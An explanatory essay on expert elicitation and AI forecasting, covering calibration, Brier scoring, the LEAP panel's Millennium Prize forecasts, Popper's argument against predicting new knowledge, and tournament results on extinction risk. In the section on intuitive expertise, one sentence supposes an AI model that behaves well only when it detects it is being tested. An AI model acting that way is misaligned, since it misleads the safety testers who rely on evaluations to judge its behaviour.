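# Can asking experts resolve uncertainty about the future of AI?

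## What expert elicitation is and what it would mean to resolve an uncertainty

Expert elicitation is a structured way to get judgements from people with relevant knowledge when the data that would answer a question are missing. Organisers often ask for a probability, but they also ask for dates, costs, ranges or a ranking of outcomes. Unlike people asking around informally, they decide beforehand whom to approach and how to combine the answers, and they put the same questions to everybody. Engineers and climate scientists used such procedures long before anyone applied them to artificial intelligence.

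AI forecasting relies on expert judgement more than most fields do. An engineer can estimate how often a valve fails by counting failures among thousands of valves. The count gives a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in a class of comparable past cases. Forecasters have no such class for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people do. They can't derive a date from theory either. Researchers have found fairly regular relations, called scaling laws, between the resources used to train a model and its performance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, counts these laws among the inputs that carry real predictive signal. But to get from a trend line to a year, somebody has to judge how long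 the trend will hold and what level of performance would be enough. The same review found that the field lacks resolved forecasts that could be used to check the people who make those judgements.

### The main formats

In a one-off survey, organisers send a single questionnaire to many experts and report the spread of the answers. This is cheap, but it records opinion at only one time. Sarma and colleagues report that between two large surveys a year apart, the median forecast date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The medians alone do not show how much of that shift came from people changing their minds and how much came from different people replying.

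In a Delphi study, a format that RAND researchers developed in the 1950s, experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds they see the others' answers and may revise their own. Anonymity is meant to keep a famous expert from swaying the group.

In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities on the same list of questions, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, sponsored the best-known tournament. Researchers called the most accurate two percent of its participants "superforecasters". They are generalists with a proven record on short-range questions. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 applied the format to human extinction and other catastrophes, where most outcomes won't be known for decades.

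A repeated panel puts questions to the same people over months or years, so a shift in the results reflects changed minds rather than a different sample. Unlike the other methods, adversarial collaboration need not produce a number as its main result. People who disagree work together to find their cruxes (the sub-questions whose answers would change someone's view of the main question) and the tests that might answer them.

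### What a probability means here

In most of these formats, experts give probabilities, which are degrees of belief. A forecaster who gives a 60 percent chance that something will happen by 2040 is stating how strongly she expects it, not how often it would happen over many repetitions, since there will be only one 2040. She should also regard risking three dollars to win two on the event as a fair bet.

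A single forecast of 60 percent cannot turn out right or wrong, but one can check many forecasts for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. About 60 percent of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 60 percent should happen. A person who states the base rate every time may be perfectly calibrated and tell nobody anything new, so organisers use scoring rules that also reward boldness when it is justified. A common one, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes the probability is *p* but states *q* should expect a score of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*². That sum is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so she does best by stating what she believes. Organisers can compute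 the score only after the outcome is known.

### Four meanings of "resolve"

A minister who wants experts to resolve an uncertainty about AI could be hoping for any of four things. The answer might become something anyone can look up. The experts might come to agree. A single expert might become more certain. Or the minister might get an estimate worth acting on. In easy cases all four happen together, which is probably why people seldom separate them, but some can easily happen without the others.

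Experts can agree on a claim without having proved it. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, mathematicians widely assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, was true. Nobody had an accepted proof during that time.

Experts can also reach agreement without reducing their combined uncertainty. Suppose two experts forecast what share of American work hours AI will assist in 2030. One expects 10 percent and the other 30, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. A pool that weights them equally has a variance of 125, which is the average of their own variances (25) plus the variance of their two central estimates (100). Suppose they then talk until both expect 20 percent, each with a standard deviation of about 11 points. They now agree completely, but the pooled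 variance is still about 125, because each expert has become more uncertain.

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for 51 percent of the total variation in forecasts about AI, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other 49 percent. If every expert moved to the same central estimate but stayed as unsure as before, about half of the variation would remain.

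One expert can become more certain while the rest of the group does not. She may read a document her colleagues haven't read, or stop thinking about the alternatives. Either can narrow her range of estimates, but the narrower range may not contain the truth.

A decision may not require experts to agree. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a contingency without waiting for consensus on its probability. If a precaution is justified whenever the chance of an event is above 10 percent, an expert who says 30 percent and an expert who says 80 percent support the same choice. Their disagreement matters if the threshold is 50 percent, because then only the second estimate justifies the precaution. Even people who accept the same forecast may disagree about what to do. In the RAND review's example, a government official and a venture capitalist may weigh security risks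 against the benefits of innovation differently.

An observable answer can arrive too late for the decision that depended on it, and it may take even longer to be recognized. According to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in topology, in 2002 and 2003. The organization that had offered a prize for solving the problem announced the award in 2010.

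### A question that events settled

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven open problems and offered a $1 million prize for solving each. A 2025 forecast about these Millennium Prize Problems is a good test of what elicitation can resolve.

The forecasters belonged to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. It consists of 339 experts (computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from industry), with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. Participants answer a survey every month, and the organisers plan to continue for at least three years. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first surveys. Participants see in advance how the organisers will settle each question, and on suitable questions their pay depends on their accuracy.

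In the panel's second survey, experts estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. Murphy and colleagues report a median of 60 percent for 2040, with a quarter of the experts above 81 percent and a quarter below 30.

In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a co-author of the panel's report, explained how he arrived at his numbers. The base rate gave him little to go on, since only one of the seven problems had been solved since 2000, and the problems had been around for roughly a century on average. He said he did not know whether AI's results on mathematical benchmarks were a useful guide. The biggest influence on his forecast was a remark from early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that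 the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. His forecast therefore depended largely on how far he believed an executive. Mayland settled on 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040. For 2030, the experts' median was 20.4 percent and the superforecasters' was 20.5 percent, about half his figure, so the two groups agreed almost exactly but were still far from certain.

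Mayland gave 2 percent for 2027, and he had a solid basis for it in the Clay Institute's rules. The institute will consider a solution only after it has appeared in a qualifying outlet, been in print for two years and won general acceptance among mathematicians. Almost nothing could meet those conditions by the end of 2027. Reading the rules made Mayland nearly sure, although neither his colleagues' views nor the state of mathematics had changed.

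On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day two groups of Lean specialists declared their "full confidence" in it, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026). There is little doubt that Claude's share of the work was substantial. Alpöge wrote in the announcement, reproduced in TheZvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Another of the seven Millennium Prize problems had been solved in September, when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI proof that the equations of fluid motion can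 break down.

Another round of questions to the panel would not have produced this answer. In a comment that TheZvi also quotes, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said that forecasters "still had Riemann at 2035" a week before the proof.

If the panel's question for 2040 resolves to yes, a forecast of 81 percent gets a Brier score of about 0.04, the median forecast of 60 percent gets 0.16, and a forecast of 30 percent gets 0.49. These scores rank the forecasts on this one question, but they do not show that the low forecasters were badly calibrated, since events that a well-calibrated person rates at 30 percent should happen about three times in ten.

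The question has not yet resolved. The panel's criteria require credible reports by the Clay Mathematics Institute that AI, or people who testify to substantial AI assistance, have found a solution. A majority of five specialist mathematicians must then agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably indispensable. MathWorld lists the Riemann hypothesis as mathematically solved but gives its status at the institute as "active". The institute's *Ενημέρωση για τα Προβλήματα της Χιλιετίας* (2026), a Greek translation of its statement of 4 December, describes Alpöge's announcement as an event of enormous historic significance. It adds that the institute's rules concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding, and that an unhurried evaluation still has value. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC "We haven't decided" when speaking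 of the prize, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*.

The scores of the 2027 forecasts depend on what the organisers count as a solution. If they treat the December statement as a credible report of one, and the five mathematicians agree, Mayland's 2 percent will score very badly. If they wait until the prize conditions are met, which cannot happen before late 2028, his 2 percent will score almost perfectly, even though the theorem was proved thirteen months before the deadline. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on a public forecasting site, requires that the AI work independently and that its proof appear in a peer-reviewed journal, so Alpöge's joint work with Claude may not count. The median forecast on that question, from 17 forecasters, was December 2035.

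### Revised forecasts with no answer in sight

Most of what people want to know about AI can't be checked the way a mathematical proof can. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's answers when it returned to the large questions in April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it comes, expected it by 2050, with a one-in-four chance of 2039 or earlier. The superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

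Despite the title, the institute published no earlier AGI date from the panel to compare with these, so the size of any revision is unknown. It did measure how forecasts of AI's overall impact by 2040 changed, using a ten-level scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 8 on the scale is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose in nine months from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their old answer, while 15 percent moved up by more than that and 11 percent moved down. These are real changes of mind, but when the organisers first asked the question, they told participants that they would never resolve it because it was "inherently subjective".

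For AGI, the organisers instead defined the event as more than half of the panel's members agreeing that AGI exists, so the experts' agreement serves as the answer. This makes a question scorable, but it also makes the results easy to misread. An earlier question of the same type asked what share of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average for "rapid" was 23 percent. Murphy and colleagues at first presented this as a 23 percent chance of a rapid-progress world, but it was a forecast of the share of panelists who would choose "rapid". Someone who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would still answer 25 percent. Readers pointed out the error in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute revised its text.

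### Mapping a debate instead of settling it

Before the panel existed, the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project had given up on settling such questions. It was building a software model of the arguments about catastrophe from advanced AI, with the main hypotheses and cruxes as nodes and the relations between them as links. In a 2021 post about elicitation, the team observed that many forecasting projects have the advantage of concrete questions that will soon be answered, but that questions about AI safety are mostly not of this kind. The team chose to study how experts understand the debates, and did not want to spend effort settling debates that people already understood or that were "not resolvable even in theory".

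Before asking for any probabilities, the team planned to give experts cards with terms from the field, ask them to sort the cards into groups and get them to talk about why. They reasoned that it is useless to ask for the date of human-level machine intelligence if respondents mean different things by it or reject the concept. By then they had tried the sorting only among themselves, and they admitted that they did not know how to summarise the results except by describing them at length. They made the remark about debates that nobody could resolve in passing, without saying which debates they meant or why nobody could resolve them.

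At least four obstacles could keep an uncertainty from being resolved, and the Millennium Prize question faced all four. In 2025 nobody could know whether a proof was one year away or fifty. Forecasters with the same benchmarks and public statements could still weigh them differently. The people who checked the Lean code used a different definition of "solved" from the one in the prize rules. And whether a proof that no human yet fully understands deserves the million dollars depends on what one thinks mathematics is for, which is a question of value.

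## Facts about the future that nobody can know yet, and some that nobody will ever know

The Millennium Prize forecasters of 2025 could not have learned the answer from a colleague, because nobody knew it. Asking more people works well when one of them already knows the answer and poorly when none of them does, so a survey's usefulness depends on which kind of uncertainty it addresses.

### Chance, missing knowledge and deep uncertainty

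Risk analysts distinguish uncertainty due to chance ("aleatory") from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge ("epistemic"). The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) illustrates the difference with a detector that sometimes gives a false alarm. Engineers can test the detector until they know its false alarm rate very well, but they still won't know whether it will give a false alarm on a particular day.

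AI has an element of chance too. A language model normally picks each word at random from a weighted list of candidates, so it may solve a hard problem on one attempt and fail on the next. An evaluator who has run the problem a thousand times may know that the model succeeds 30 percent of the time, but she can't say what it will do on the next run, and neither can any expert she might ask. (Someone who knew exactly how the computer generated its random numbers could say. What counts as chance depends partly on what an analyst is able to look into.)

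*Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty* (Fox and Ulkumen, 2011) describes cases of pure missing knowledge, in which people are unsure whether a single claim is or will be true and attribute their doubt to a lack of information or expertise. One example is whether a company trained its model on the questions of a public test. GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option 57 percent of the time on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of expert-level knowledge, which Sarma and colleagues mention as a reason to suspect that the model had been trained on the questions. The company's engineers could find out by searching the training data, but outside experts could only guess, however many were asked.

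The National Academies warn that more research can uncover sources of uncertainty that nobody had recognised. An honest analyst may therefore end up less certain than before, but better able to make a decision.

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, made a different distinction. He used "risk" for situations where people know how outcomes are distributed in a group of similar cases, either by calculation or from statistics, and "uncertainty" for situations so unusual that nobody can form such a group. By this definition, the arrival of AGI is an uncertainty, unlike the failure rate of a valve. Knight conceded that the difference has no effect on conduct when only one case is at stake, because a person expresses her opinion as odds and treats it like any other probability. A panelist who answers 60 percent in a survey is doing roughly the same thing.

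Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, saw no scientific basis for calculating probabilities for a European war, the price of copper in twenty years' time, or the obsolescence of a new invention: "We simply do not know." He did not consider roulette uncertain in this sense, and he considered the weather only moderately so. He added that people have to act anyway, so they behave as if they had done the calculation. Forecasting tournaments suggest that he overstated his case for the near future, since some people forecast political events over months better than others do, but nobody has shown the same for inventions twenty years ahead.

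Researchers who study decisions now use the term "deep uncertainty". RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* applies it to cases where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, which model describes the system, what probabilities to put into it, or how to value the outcomes. Often they can't list all the outcomes either.

Forecasts of AGI have these problems, starting with the choice of model. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes a long dispute between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects technology as a whole to keep growing exponentially, and the forecaster Theodore Modis, who expects an S-curve that flattens out. Early data hardly help to choose between them. A standard (logistic) S-curve that has reached a tenth of its ceiling is only 10 percent below the exponential curve it initially followed, a gap that measurement error could easily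 hide. The probabilities are just as uncertain. Some forecasters start from the amount of computation a human brain performs, and according to Sarma and colleagues, estimates of that amount span orders of magnitude. A survey of ten thousand experts would show how many support each curve and each estimate, but not which are right. Sarma and colleagues suggest that some of these disputes may not be resolved until a conceptual breakthrough reframes the question, because the participants lack shared standards for what counts as evidence.

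### Not yet: Popper's argument

A breakthrough of that kind would be new knowledge, and the philosopher Karl Popper thought he could show by logic alone that nobody can predict new knowledge. His target was "historicism", his name for the belief that social scientists should aim to predict history and can do so by finding its laws or trends. Marxism was the main example. He summed up his argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), which Vaden Masrani quotes at length in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion*:

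1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history, meaning a social science that predicts events as theoretical physics does.
5. Therefore historicists have the wrong aim, and historicism collapses.

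The first premise is hard to deny for AI, since the forecasts are mostly about new knowledge. The argument depends mainly on the second premise, which Popper defended briefly by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". For example, anyone who had predicted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis line by line in 2025 would already have had the proof. *Can we predict the future course of history?* also quotes Popper's claim to have formally proved that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. He did not publish that proof until 1982.

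Popper ruled out predicting history only to the extent that the growth of knowledge affects it, and he allowed predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. His formal result also concerns what a predictor can foresee about itself, which leaves room for one person to know what others will learn later. Levent Alpöge, for example, knew on 19 November 2026 what other mathematicians would learn the next day. When knowledge is spread this unevenly, a survey can reveal something before it becomes public if it reaches someone who already knows and is free to answer.

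In *Popper and the Course of History*, published in Mises Wire, David Gordon objects that the second premise is true only because of how Popper defines future knowledge. If the phrase means "what people will know later and don't know now", then nobody can know it now by definition. Similarly, a professor could tell his class that they can't know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to, but this wouldn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Because unforeseen discoveries have always shaped history, Gordon would bet that they will continue to, but this is evidence from experience, not a proof. He also mentions, but does not rely on, the more familiar objection that some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to make a television set.

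According to Fisher and Severini, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1983 that people could be surer that a technological "singularity" was coming than of the technical process that would produce it. The singularity would be a runaway transformation driven by machines more intelligent than humans. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places such speculation on the border between the technological prediction Popper accepted and the prophecy he attacked.

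Forecasts that don't specify a mechanism usually rest on trends in compute, the processing power available for AI. Max Daniel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied to Masrani that climate scientists also project current trends forward. He said one can similarly calculate what it would cost to buy as much computation as a brain performs if Moore's Law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, continued. Masrani answers that climate forecasts rest on physical laws, which hold everywhere and always, whereas AI forecasts extrapolate trends that eventually stop, as a toddler's growth does.

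Daniel's example is a conditional prediction, which Popper allowed. To turn it into a date for AGI, a forecaster has to assume that the trend will last and that the compute will be enough. People have misjudged how long trends will last in both directions. Fisher and Severini report that early in the last century the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from coal extraction and expected technical progress to resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at about 72 percent. Twenty years later the American figure was around 92 percent and still rising. On whether the compute will be enough, Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, but a bad guide to tasks that AI cannot do at all,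 which should produce most of the future economic gains.

Sarma and colleagues rank the evidence in much the same order. They rate compute trends as a highly robust signal, the continuation of scaling laws as a medium one, and specific dates for AGI as a poor one.

The Riemann proof fits this ranking fairly well, with one exception. Most of the expert panel foresaw the capability without knowing how it would come about, but they did much worse on the timing. The exception is Demis Hassabis's remark about a year and a half, which was close on the timing, although other companies got there first. One executive's good guess isn't a method, but it shows that a person near the work can sometimes predict when a discovery will come without having made it.

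So the television objection does refute the view that Popper ruled out all forecasts of technology, and Masrani goes too far when he calls "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" a completely nonsensical prediction. But a forecast that a technology will arrive leaves out much of what a government would want to know. Someone who foresaw television in 1900 could not have told a regulator which parts would catch fire. Similarly, experts can say how fast the inputs to AI are growing, which obstacles remain and what result would change their minds, but they can't describe the faults of a system that depends on an idea nobody has had yet.

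### Possibilities missing from the list

Even a careful survey can ask about the wrong set of futures. Knight mentions "occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement. The National Academies describe a less dramatic version, in which analysts do not consider a relevant variable at all. Vinge's 1983 argument had a gap of this kind. Fisher and Severini point out that he added only ten years later that people would race to build superintelligent machines to gain an advantage. Competition between laboratories and between countries is now central to most discussions of AI, but Vinge left it out of an early and influential forecast despite having thought about the subject more than almost anybody.

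An omission of this kind distorts every number in a survey. Fisher and Severini describe three futures, in which technical progress stagnates, stays steady or explodes, and remark that development might also run in cycles. Suppose experts consider only the first three and give them 50, 30 and 20 percent. If cycles deserve 20 percent and take it proportionally from the others, the first three fall to 40, 24 and 16. The experts' percentages were all too high, even though the ratios between them were right. Organisers can reduce the distortion by adding "something else" to the list, and experts can estimate its probability by considering how often earlier lists left out what happened. But they can't say what that something else is, and here Popper's second premise holds without qualification.

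### Not fixed until someone chooses

Some answers don't exist yet because they depend on decisions people haven't made, and a forecast can influence those decisions. Moore's Law, the standard example, began as an observation about chips, and the semiconductor industry then adopted it as a baseline for its plans. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" (quoted by Sarma and colleagues), because companies believed they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with it. Sarma and colleagues add that optimistic forecasts of AGI may speed up development by attracting money and talent, and that pessimistic ones may slow it down. They don't consider this influence bad in itself, since a shared forecast can help companies and governments coordinate.

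Fisher and Severini are more worried. They argue that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors have come to believe that it is. Expert surveys may have helped spread that belief. The philosopher Nick Bostrom relied on surveys in *Superintelligence* (2014) when he wrote that human-level machine intelligence would probably arrive by mid-century. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, two of OpenAI's founders, endorsed the book.

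A forecast that affects its own outcome may have no accurate value, or more than one. Suppose a government will restrict a dangerous model if a panel puts the chance of a serious accident at 50 percent or more, and the restrictions would cut that chance from 80 percent to 10. If the panel publishes 80 percent, the government restricts the model and the chance falls to 10. If it publishes 10 percent, the government does nothing and the chance stays at 80. Any number the panel publishes will be wrong. Now suppose investors will fund a project if the panel gives it at least a 50 percent chance of success, and the project has a 90 percent chance with the money and 20 percent without. Then 90 and 20 are both accurate forecasts, and the panel cannot choose between them on the evidence. In both cases the experts know everything relevant about the technology. They would do better to publish the probabilities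 with and without the restrictions or the funding, and leave the decision to the government or the investors.

Those people are badly placed to give probabilities of their own. The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn have argued that someone who is deciding what to do cannot coherently assign a probability to doing it. One of their arguments starts from the idea that the odds a person will accept on a bet show how likely she thinks an outcome is. Suppose a laboratory head is offered a bet that she will release a model next month. She can make sure that she wins, so whether she takes the bet depends on how much money is on offer and how much she wants to release the model anyway. Her choice therefore does not show how likely she thinks the release is. Levi defended the position in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, a reply to his critic Wlodek Rabinowicz.

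Alan Hájek rejects the position in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016). He examines the main arguments for it, including the one about betting, and suggests several uses for probabilities of one's own actions. A laboratory head who is about to promise a delay, and whose laboratory has already broken two such promises, would be foolish to ignore that record when judging whether the new promise will be kept. Katia Vavova, in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), accepts some of Hájek's criticisms but thinks he missed the best version of the thesis and that a real puzzle remains.

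*Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a hypothetical experiment in which you volunteer to have neuroscientists implant a chip that controls your thoughts and behaviour. They tell you that they will send you for a walk around campus at lunchtime, and you believe them, so you predict that you will go. Someone who decides to take a lunchtime walk also forms a view of what she will do, but she bases it on her reasons for going, not on evidence that she will go.

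The dispute matters less for elicitation than it might seem, because the thesis concerns only the person who is deciding. An observer can still estimate what a laboratory or a ministry will do. (Amanda Askell considers a stronger claim in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), that even an observer with full information could not always predict a free agent who uses no randomness, such as one who hears every prediction and is disposed to do the opposite.) The story does suggest that organisers should be careful with answers from insiders. In his remark about the prize problems, Hassabis was reporting evidence and also, to some extent, a plan. Insiders are the best source on what they intend and what would make them change course, but outsiders are better placed to say how often such intentions are carried out, because they can count past cases.

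### Never

Other questions will stay open however long people wait. If a government decides against a pause in AI development, nobody will ever observe what the pause would have done. Medical researchers can estimate a treatment's effect by comparing thousands of treated and untreated patients, but there is only one history of AI. Comparing countries with different laws helps a little, though less when those countries all use the same models.

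Forecasts that assume nothing changes can become untestable in the same way. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) concluded that if growth trends continued, the limits would become evident by 2072 and bring a sudden decline in population and industry. Masrani counts the book among the failures of extrapolation. But if the trends change first, the forecast is never tested, and its supporters can say that the warning worked. Experts can examine the causal reasoning in such a case and rule out bad accounts of it, but their answer will remain an estimate.

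A risk that did not materialise leaves a similar gap. Suppose a company releases a model after its experts put the chance of a disaster at 5 percent, and no disaster follows. Critics say the true figure was 1 percent or less, and the experts say everybody was lucky. The outcome does little to settle the disagreement. Both forecasts get excellent Brier scores, 0.0025 for 5 percent and 0.0001 for 1 percent. The probability of no disaster was 0.99 if the risk was 1 percent and 0.95 if it was 5 percent, so the outcome shifts the odds between the two figures by only about 4 percent. Shifting the odds by a factor of twenty would take 73 independent releases of the same kind, all without a disaster, and nobody will have that many comparable releases of a new technology.

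There may not have been a true figure. Knight says that it doesn't matter how unique a case is if one can calculate a real probability for it. If the danger had come from a model that misbehaves at random on one run in twenty, testers could have rerun it and confirmed the 5 percent. But if the number expressed how strongly the experts believed in a disaster, others can only judge afterwards whether that belief was reasonable given what the experts knew. Other specialists can make that judgment. They may also find new evidence about how close the disaster came, which would improve the estimate, but it would still be an estimate and not an observation.

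Extinction is the extreme case, because if it happens nobody will be left to score the forecasts. A question about extinction by 2100 can be scored only if the answer is no, and then those who said zero will have the best scores. The Brier score therefore no longer rewards people for stating what they believe. Someone who believes *p* and states *q* would normally have an expected score of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², where lower is better. The first term drops out because it applies only if extinction happens, and the rest is smallest when *q* is zero, whatever the forecaster believes. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent should therefore say zero if she only wants a good score. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had to reward people for such questions in some other way, for example by how well they predicted one another's answers.

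## What a forecast is worth when nobody can check it

When people can't check a forecast, they usually judge the forecaster instead. A patient trusts a surgeon partly because earlier operations went well, and a government might hope to choose among AI experts the same way. This works if past successes came from a skill that also applies to the new question.

### Where skill comes from

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career on experiments in which intuitive judgement went wrong, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, studied fire commanders and other professionals whose intuition served them well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust, and found to their surprise that they mostly agreed. They concluded that the environment must be regular enough to offer cues to what will happen next, and that the person must have had the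 chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Traders who pick individual stocks fail the first condition, because if public information could predict a price, the price would already reflect it. An expert's confidence does little to distinguish such cases. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence often depends on how consistent the information is, and that even weak information can be very consistent.

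Long-range political forecasting also fails. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about fifteen years testing the predictions of highly educated political experts, and their long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the task rather than the experts. They remark that the twentieth century would surely have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody can say how. Tetlock's later tournaments did find skilled forecasters, though only on questions that closed within months. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock proposed extending that work to human extinction, but said the gains might be limited to forecasts one to five years ahead.

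People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and since he didn't wash his hands in between, he gave them the disease. An AI safety tester would have a similar problem if a model behaved well only when it detected that it was being tested. Each good result would make her more confident without improving her predictions of how the model behaves elsewhere.

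A few questions about AI meet both conditions reasonably well. An engineer who runs small training experiments every week finds out within days whether she predicted the results correctly, and the results follow scaling laws fairly regularly. Benchmark scores a year ahead are harder to predict, because only a few results arrive at a time and a new training method can break the pattern a forecaster has learned. Nobody has had any feedback yet on forecasts of AGI's arrival, or can ever learn from feedback on forecasts of extinction.

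The same person may therefore be an expert on one AI question and an amateur on another. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal. In their examples, auditors can be good with accounts receivable but poor at noticing fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A researcher who trains language models has had little practice at predicting how governments respond to accidents or how armies use software, and an estimate of extinction risk depends on these too.

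Kahneman and Klein were writing about quick intuitive judgements, whereas tournament participants have time to calculate. But someone who builds a spreadsheet still has to choose many of its inputs by judgement, and without feedback she can't find out that she is choosing them badly.

### 169 people and four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was the most ambitious attempt to get good judgements about extinction even though nobody can check them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They made forecasts for dates from the near future to 2100, explained their reasons and tried to change one another's minds. The organisers offered money for good forecasts and for persuasive arguments.

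The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Opinions also differed widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 percent or more and another quarter gave 0.25 percent or less, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave 1 percent or more. In Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, reported that the experts put extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 percent and the superforecasters at 1 percent. The groups were proportionally closer on catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years, at 20 percent and 9 percent. Karger added that nobody really knows how to elicit very low probabilities, so all these numbers could be too high or too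 low.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of arguing. In a later adversarial collaboration, the views of sceptics and people worried about AI also converged very little.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues think this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing the evidence carefully. They find it less puzzling if people look for support for what they already believe, and do so more freely when they are less likely to get an embarrassing score. In support of this, they found that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* also describes much more agreement about AI in the near term than about its risks. But people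 might agree more about the next few years simply because less can change in that time, whether or not anyone scores their forecasts.

### What the first scores showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The results, published in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, show that both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they assigned in 2022 to outcomes that later occurred.

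| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (expert-level multiple choice) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Experts and superforecasters made the opposite mistake on climate technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

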